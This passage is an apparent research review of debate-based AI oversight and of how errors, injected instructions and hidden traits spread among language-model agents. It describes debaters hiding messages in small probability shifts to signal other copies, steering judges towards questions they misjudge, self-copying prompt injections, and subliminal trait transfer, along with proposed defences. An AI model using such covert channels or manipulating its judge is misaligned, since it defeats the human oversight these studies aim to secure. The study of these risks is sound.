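Only the first part assumes stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still stop her from gaining by lying, but she may be unable to earn the full reward for a true answer, which makes the method less useful. Developers can detect this because Alice's average payoff stays below a level they know in advance. She needs only one stable argument for each true answer, so training gives her a reason to look for one.

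Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is healthy to be suspicious of unstable arguments when people have to make fuzzy judgements. Mathematics is probably an exception, they say, because a proof may need every step. They suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts and debate could handle the rest.

The theorem also has practical limits. Bob's work grows with the number q of subclaims in each split, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. Bob must also adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each one to Alice.

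The main theorem in the earlier preprint contained an error. The preprint defined stability using the probability that one subclaim is true given the others. Three researchers found the error, fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, and became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

### Sampling a tree of claims

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then proposed a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. If he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one. After the last split, a person judges a single claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

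Bob can calculate how often to pick each subclaim from how the main claim depends on them, without knowing which ones are false. Suppose the main claim is that most of five tests support a design, and Alice says that all five do. If most of the tests don't support it, at least three of her five subclaims are false, so a random choice has at least a 3/5 chance of picking a false one. In general, this chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, and here ρ is 5/3.

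A tree that splits every claim into q subclaims for d levels has qᵈ claims at the bottom, and a brute-force check would have a person judge all of them. Random debates catch a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ each time, so roughly ρᵈ debates are enough to have a good chance of catching it. The tree of 19,531 questions has 5⁶ = 15,625 at the bottom. If every split works like the five tests, with Alice claiming all five subclaims, then

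ρᵈ = (5/3)⁶ ≈ 21,

and 97 debates catch a false answer with 99% probability. A person judges 97 questions instead of 15,625.

The saving disappears when a claim is true only if every subclaim is true. "This design has no dangerous fault" requires every part to be free of faults, so ρ is 5, and ρᵈ is again 15,625. An opponent who knows which beam is faulty can still lead the judge to it, but one who has to guess gains nothing from the debate. A close vote is almost as bad. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can't be sure without checking all 50.

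Li and colleagues also prove that no debate can do much better on the same tree of claims. Whatever the rules, Bob and the judge together need a number of human answers proportional to ρᵈ if they can learn about human judgement only by asking. Beating this limit would require some further knowledge of how people judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like the code of a program, but they leave open whether weaker knowledge would help.

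This method handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate and gives a stronger guarantee. The honest strategy works on each question, not only on average, and neither debater has to adapt it to the other. But Alice still has to find a stable argument, and everyone has to agree on how to combine the evidence. Sixty-six papers that reuse one dataset are much weaker evidence than sixty-six independent ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in its online forum version, warns that existing forms of debate may not work for alignment research because they have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

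### Correct verdicts with a hidden purpose

All these guarantees concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and each piece of evidence may be accurate, but the judge also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which the debate never tested.

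Holland and colleagues describe this threat with a framework they call strategic interactive oversight. Each debater has a task, such as winning, and may also have a hidden aim that depends on what the debate conveys. The danger, which they call task-admissible latent optimisation, is that the debater pursues the hidden aim as far as it can while still doing well enough at the task. Even when the theorems guarantee an honest winning strategy, a debater can have other winning strategies that serve its hidden aim better.

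In one worked example using the 2023 rules for human answers that vary, Alice wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact. At every step, she raises her reported probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. Bob must tolerate small differences because honest estimates vary too. With K = 1, Alice can shift each report by up to about 0.04 percentage points while changing her chance of winning by at most 1.5 percentage points.

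A single shift that small reveals almost nothing, but the information adds up in proportion to

Δ² × T,

where T is the number of steps. At the largest shift Bob tolerates, this product reaches one after about six million steps. By then, the record can give away a substantial share of the hidden fact, though the theorem doesn't fix the exact share. It assumes that the outcome of each step is at least slightly uncertain.

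Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a stronger cross-examination in which Bob may also object to drift. Alice's reports drift when the recent ones lean in one direction on average, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. The smallest shift Bob can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps he examines. If he looks back over 10,000 steps, Alice has to keep her shifts below about 0.007 percentage points, and Δ² × T doesn't reach one until about 225 million steps. The judge has to do more work to settle a drift objection. The check also doesn't stop every hidden message, because Alice could vary the direction of her shifts in a prearranged pattern that averages out to zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could decode it.

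If a tree has a corrupted answerer, hidden messages could matter as much as false answers. The answerer could win every debate honestly and still use the record to signal to other copies of the same answerer. Limiting message length would make this harder but would also leave less room for the debate itself.

### What the proofs take for granted about people

The theorems treat the human oracle's answer to any small question as correct. In the caffeine example, the right conclusion is the one people would reach if they followed the instructions and made every judgement call themselves. The theorem guarantees that debate reaches that conclusion with a fraction of the effort. If people would misjudge some of the studies, a full human review would contain the same mistakes, so the debate could satisfy the theorem and still reach a false conclusion.

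The proofs differ in how much they allow people to disagree. The 2018 theorem allows no disagreement. The 2023 rules allow it, but they require each question to have a fixed share of people who would say yes and each answer to be independent of the others. The prover-estimator proof and the proof by Li and colleagues again assume a judge with one fixed answer to each question.

An adversarial question can make these answers unreliable, which violates an assumption of the debate rules. Suppose one of the studies contains a passage that persuades nine readers in ten that its methods are sound when they aren't. Under the 2023 rules, Alice wins a dispute about the passage by reporting a 10% chance that a person will see a flaw. Bob would lose if he reported what he knew about the study instead of how people would react to it. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's payoff at the last stage depends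 on the judge's answer, so he gains nothing by correcting the judge's mistake, and training would teach him to predict it.

Stable arguments don't remove the problem, although they are designed to survive errors in individual subclaims. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the judge could be wrong about 16 of those 66 without changing the majority. But she judges only one paper, and her answer decides the debate. A dishonest Bob who knows which paper she will misjudge can ignore the rule about choosing at random and pick that one. A program that made the random choice for him would reduce the risk to about one in 66 at that level. It would not stop a dishonest Alice from building her argument entirely from claims that fool the judge.

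The proofs also assume that the oracle has no memory. A person who reads a threat and gives in to it may answer every later question differently, so theorems about independent answers don't apply to them. Developers can satisfy the assumption by using a fresh copy of a model for each judgement.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect adversarial questions even if nobody plants them. Training against human reviewers removes the mistakes they catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly the kind they miss. Debaters trained against a judge are under similar pressure to lead her to the small questions she gets wrong.

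### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposes a way to tolerate some systematic human mistakes. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Irving lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up no more than a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate turns to a question in that set, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. So if people's real mistakes are no more common than ε, her success can't depend on them.

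The limited allowance would also help when debaters screen questions for danger, because Bob couldn't reject every inconvenient question. If a program checked each question against Bob's set of rejected questions before showing it to the judge, nobody would have to read the rejected ones. The allowance must still cover every dangerous question that Alice might use, and the judge could read a dangerous question that Bob left out.

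Bob can't write out his whole set because it could be enormous. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the program asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so that his earlier answers can't influence later ones. It also tries Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have thought about many questions in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to let him work out his choices during the debate. The program can't give each branch its own share of the allowed rejections, because different branches may ask the same question.

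A harder problem is deciding which questions to count in "a share of all questions". Irving contrasts the questions people ordinarily receive with those that trained debaters put to the judge. People might be wrong about only one ordinary question in 10,000, but debaters might steer them almost entirely towards that one. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no protection.

Measuring Bob's allowance against ordinary questions can also give him too much power. Suppose there are a billion ordinary questions, all equally common, and ε is 1 in 10,000. Bob may overrule the judge on 100,000 questions. The tree has only 15,625 questions at the bottom, so if they are all among the billion, Bob can overrule the judge on every one and Alice can never win. A commenter raised a similar objection using questions about whether computer programs ever stop running. Everything relevant to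 one program is a tiny share of all such questions, so Bob could reject it all.

Developers could measure the share of questions people get right using only the questions that debaters put to the judge, which they can read from the records. The assumption would then cover the relevant questions, but it would be much harder to believe, because people would have to be almost always right about questions chosen by systems that learned to beat them. The objection about adversarial questions is that people may not be that reliable.

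Nobody has a good way to set ε either. The same commenter asked how an experiment could measure it when many of the questions have no answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers for comparison, if the researchers know which questions to sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This method bases ε on how much caution the project can tolerate rather than how often people are wrong, and the person who suggested it admitted that it wasn't a great option.

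Some human errors are predictable. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes building known cognitive biases into tests of debate. It also proposes using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures people's ability to tell true from false separately from their tendency to say "true". Such tests could help with biases that psychologists have already described. Irving's method is for mistakes that nobody has located, and a question that corrupts its reader would probably exploit one of these.

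### From proofs to experiments

These papers offer proofs and proposals but report no trials with language models or human judges. The main practical product so far is the computer-checked proof of the 2023 theorem about varying human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their work on prover-estimator debate by advising experimenters to give the two debaters different jobs, with one defending a solution and the other estimating where it might be wrong. Researchers could get the estimates by sampling a model's answer several times or by reading the probability it gives to "true" at each step.

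Existing experiments come close to testing parts of the new rules. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found some evidence that debate helps limited judges assess the work of language models. They also cite a large project in mathematical reasoning, published in 2025, that trained one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise the criticisms. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters different roles, as the theory recommends, but Bob wrote criticisms and didn't assign probabilities to subclaims. None of these studies tests whether the new rules stop debaters from benefiting from obfuscated arguments.

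Testing the human-oracle assumption would require questions that the experimenters know will mislead the judge, and debaters who could discover those questions during training. The experiment by Carro and colleagues had judges with known false beliefs, but its debaters had no such training.

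## How corruption spreads among language-model agents

Programmers now build systems in which one language model splits a task among copies of itself, or several models pass work to each other. These are the existing systems most similar to the tree, and researchers have measured what happens in them when one model or one message goes wrong. The results give evidence about whether the other answerers catch a bad answer, how far it spreads and what stops it. They can't show whether some question would corrupt a careful human, because the answerers are language models.

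### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for models to handle texts too long for them to read. A program stores the text as a variable, and the top model sees only a few facts about it, such as its length and a short opening passage. That model writes code that cuts out pieces of the text and calls a model on each one, and those models may split their pieces again. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 58 with one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76 with three levels.

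The top model works much like a copy in meta-execution, which handles a message through pointers without reading its contents. But Zhang and colleagues split texts because they are long, not to make them safe. Some model still reads each piece, and a piece can be long enough to contain a whole argument.

Extra levels of calls don't always help. On questions about a codebase, the score rose from 58 with no calls to 66 with two levels, then fell to 58 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, found that a second level often lowered accuracy. Some lower-level models made up physical constants instead of looking for them in the text. One query ran for more than twelve minutes because the model kept starting new calls to recheck answers it already had.

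*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that having a model call itself on subtasks keeps some errors from spreading. The parent call receives only the answer to a subtask, so mistakes in the discarded working can't mislead it or the other branches. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover mistakes that change the answer, and nobody measured the effect. Discarding the working also removes text that an inspector would want to read.

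*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, the system that completed a million steps without an error. Each call handled a single step. As well as using voting, the program discarded any output whose structure suggested an error, particularly an error that other samples might share. This filter targets the errors that voting can't remove, but it works only when bad answers look odd, and a corrupted answerer would try to write one that looks normal.

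### One faulty agent in a team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or used a program to insert errors into its messages. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models, and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

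Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The drop was largest in programming, at 22.6%, and smallest in translation, at 4.7%.

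A tree of questions may not share this advantage, even though it looks like a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the agent at the top could compare several agents' versions of the same answer. In amplification, Ruth normally gets one answer to each subquestion, so she has nothing to compare it with unless several copies answer the same subquestion.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking when the agents were sound but their messages were late, lost, incomplete or damaged. Their study covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks.

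| Structure | Performance lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat group | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Nearly all of the flat groups' advantage appeared when faults hit the last handover, in which one agent sends its evidence to another that checks it or decides. When that message was lost, flat groups succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two structures, compared with a difference of under one point for faults at earlier stages. Flat groups did better when the final agent could get the same evidence by another route.

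The two studies have conflicting findings about hierarchies, but the same explanation fits both. A team can withstand a bad member or message when the agents that depend on it have a second source for the same information. An efficient tree has few second sources because its subquestions don't overlap.

Zhou and colleagues also found that about a fifth of failures gave no immediate signal. Among failures where only part of a message was missing, 76.2% gave none. For example, a report on the team's diets might leave out the peanut allergy. Better models helped little. Switching models fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to a flat structure fixed between 19% and 27%.

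Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one three-agent programming team, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenges alone raised it to 70.7, and the inspector alone raised it to 74.4. Using both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

These are the best results for inspection in any of the experiments, but the conditions favored inspection. The fault came from the coder's rewritten instructions, which the inspector never received, whereas an adversarial question could corrupt both agents. In all six systems, a comment claiming that someone had already fixed a bug could lead the other agents to accept code that still contained it.

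Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Relative to a single agent, teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors by 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked, the error figure no longer helped to predict performance, so the lower figure for coordinated teams does not establish that a coordinator makes a team safe.

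Results depended heavily on the kind of task. Central coordination improved results by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and markets separately. On a planning game where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These losses came from dividing the work, with no faulty agent involved.

### Where an error starts and how far it goes

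In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent to act, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six systems they tested, including some with agents assigned to review the work, every agent eventually did.

Their model of the process has two main numbers. Let β be the chance that one message containing the error leads its reader to adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the error between rounds. A small error grows at first if

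β × ρ(A) > δ,

where A records who reads whose messages and ρ(A) measures how strongly that arrangement keeps messages circulating. For six agents who all read each other, ρ(A) is 5. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for groups that talk freely. With those values the left side is 1.85, so the error would spread even if every agent forgot it after each round.

In a tree where answers only travel upwards, ρ(A) is zero because no message can return to the agent that sent it. The condition then never holds, but an error can still reach the top. The formula therefore helps predict whether an error will keep circulating, but it is a poor guide to whether the error will reach the person who asked the question.

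Where an error started made a large difference to how far it spread. In two systems built around a central agent, errors that started at the centre always reached every agent. When they started with an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found a similar pattern for bias. Bias planted in a central agent shifted the outer agents' decisions by about 27% on the study's measure, and the central agent's own later decisions by about 22%. These results support the earlier concern about nodes near the top of the tree.

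The evidence about dense connections is mixed. The error Xie and colleagues studied spread almost immediately through groups where every agent read everything, but in *Corrupting Ties* dense connections limited the bias. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues' agents had no independent information about the outdated notice, while the agents in *Corrupting Ties* made their own decisions and could compare them. The bias also had less effect when it reached agents after they had made a decision.

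Errors often pass through several steps before they become visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems studied, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent had used. These agents failed even though they had such evidence, which a parent in the tree usually lacks.

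To stop the spread, Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents. It breaks each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back for rewriting. Between 89% and 94% of runs ended without the error, depending on how much the program checked, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. When the program detected bad claims but didn't block them, only about 3% of runs ended without the error.

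Each usable result took about 1.7 to 4.5 times as much text as with self-review. The larger limitation is that the program could look up doubtful claims in a knowledge base the researchers had built. A tree meant for questions nobody can answer has no such reference for the claims that matter most.

An inspector who reads messages may also miss part of what passes between agents. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked beliefs in networks of 18 to 42 agents and found that many shifts did not show in what the agents wrote. The study used only two random seeds, so it gives little evidence of how much the result would vary from run to run.

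### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted error spreads because agents reuse each other's work. Some messages also contain instructions to pass them on. This is closer than simple reuse to the case of the corrupted answerer who attaches a threatening proof to her reply.

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), malicious instructions that copied themselves succeeded more often than ones that did not, by 13.9% against GPT-4o and by 209% against the older GPT-3.5 in most of the tests. Those that did not copy themselves often failed to get past two agents. The self-copying instructions succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only messages from their neighbours instead of a shared history. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that labelling where each message came from significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences.

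Another early study, *Agent Smith* (2024), worked out how fast an infection would pass through a very large population of agents that chat in pairs. If c is the infected share, β the chance of infection and γ the rate of recovery, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While the infected share c is small, it changes at a rate of about β/2 − γ, so the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Above that limit, a larger population delays the spread only slightly. By the study's calculation, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds of chat than infecting a million.

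More recent results are more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied goals and beliefs that spread by persuasion through teams of six coding agents. One agent started infected and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its private memory file ended up clearly promoting the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in every model tested with them, but harmful ideas spread less. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible than busy ones.

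Two measures greatly reduced the spread. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest, few ideas spread past that second agent. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions gave them almost complete immunity. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

The result at the second hop is encouraging for the tree because every answer has to pass through a parent. But the researchers developed those ideas in teams where every agent could reach every other, and ideas developed for a chain might spread better. The warning that worked here resembles one that designers might give a human answerer. However, it was tested on models, against ideas that nobody had designed to get past it, so its success is weak evidence about how a warning would help a person facing an argument chosen to defeat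 her caution.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these messages contained the idea they spread, so a careful reader could find it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the idea spreads without appearing in the text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) recounts the standard example. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to prefer owls and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student" copy on those numbers, and the student later prefers owls too.

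A filter that checks a text's meaning can't catch a preference the text never mentions. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this by having a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary sentences about other things. Despite strict filters, two of the five preferences passed strongly to student models, two passed weakly and one did not pass at all. No human checked that the paraphrases were faithful, and the study covered only fondness for animals. It is still unknown whether dishonesty or hidden goals would pass in the same way.

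This happens through training, so in IDA it concerns the distillation step. If the old model has an unwanted trait, the new one might pick it up by training on the old model's answers, even if they are all correct and look harmless.

Short messages may not prevent this, because low-bandwidth oversight limits what one answerer reads, but the training program uses every answer. Ten thousand answers of 30 bits each add up to 300,000 bits, as much as about 225 messages of 280 random characters. However, every example in these experiments came from a teacher with the trait. In a tree with one corrupted subtree, most examples would come from sound answerers, which might dilute the effect to nothing.

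Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, designers might avoid the problem by using another training method. But the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains it there because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service for customers works.

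Answerers in the tree influence each other through messages, without any training. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* looks for a similar effect in models with fixed weights by testing whether numbers in the prompt make a particular animal a more likely answer. The measurements are delicate, since two models seemed to show a reversed effect until the analysis separated the numbers by token count.

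Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues on agents that shift each other's dispositions in this way without either one noticing. This is closer to the danger in a tree of copies, where a corrupted answerer might influence its parent through an answer that looks ordinary to any human inspector. Instructing agents to distrust suspicious messages would do little to prevent this.

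### Copies in conversation

Researchers planted the fault or trait in nearly all of these experiments. The attractor account predicts that copies can also settle into a shared pattern without a fault or an attacker, because the pattern suits them.

Anthropic found an example while testing Claude Opus 4 and described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. Long conversations between two copies of the model tended to end in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Passages of the card quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* describe conversations that steadily turned towards the topics of consciousness, existential questions and mysticism. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called the pattern "remarkably strong and unexpected". In some conversations, the copies exchanged philosophy and thanks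 but finished naturally before reaching the mystical stage.

The pattern appears in models from several companies. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to sort dialogues into six phases, the last two of which count as the bliss state. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. When messages were mapped by similarity, dialogues between copies of the same model also began in one region and ended in another, and the end points of different models formed separate clusters with some overlap. The phase classifications warrant some caution because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested.

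This is good evidence for the central claim of the attractor account, but much weaker evidence that a tree would give bad answers. The copies had no problem to solve, and each could see the whole conversation, while a copy in the tree gets a specific question and usually replies once. Since Papadopoulos and colleagues found idle agents more susceptible to ideas that spread between agents, a definite task may offer some protection too. A fair test would give copies real questions at many levels of the tree and check whether the answers become more alike than the questions justify.

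According to the same account, changing the set-up can remove an attractor. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 (about 46%) it was performativity, meaning whether the speakers were only putting on a show. About half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself. Changing the model removed the old favourite topic, but another usually took its place.
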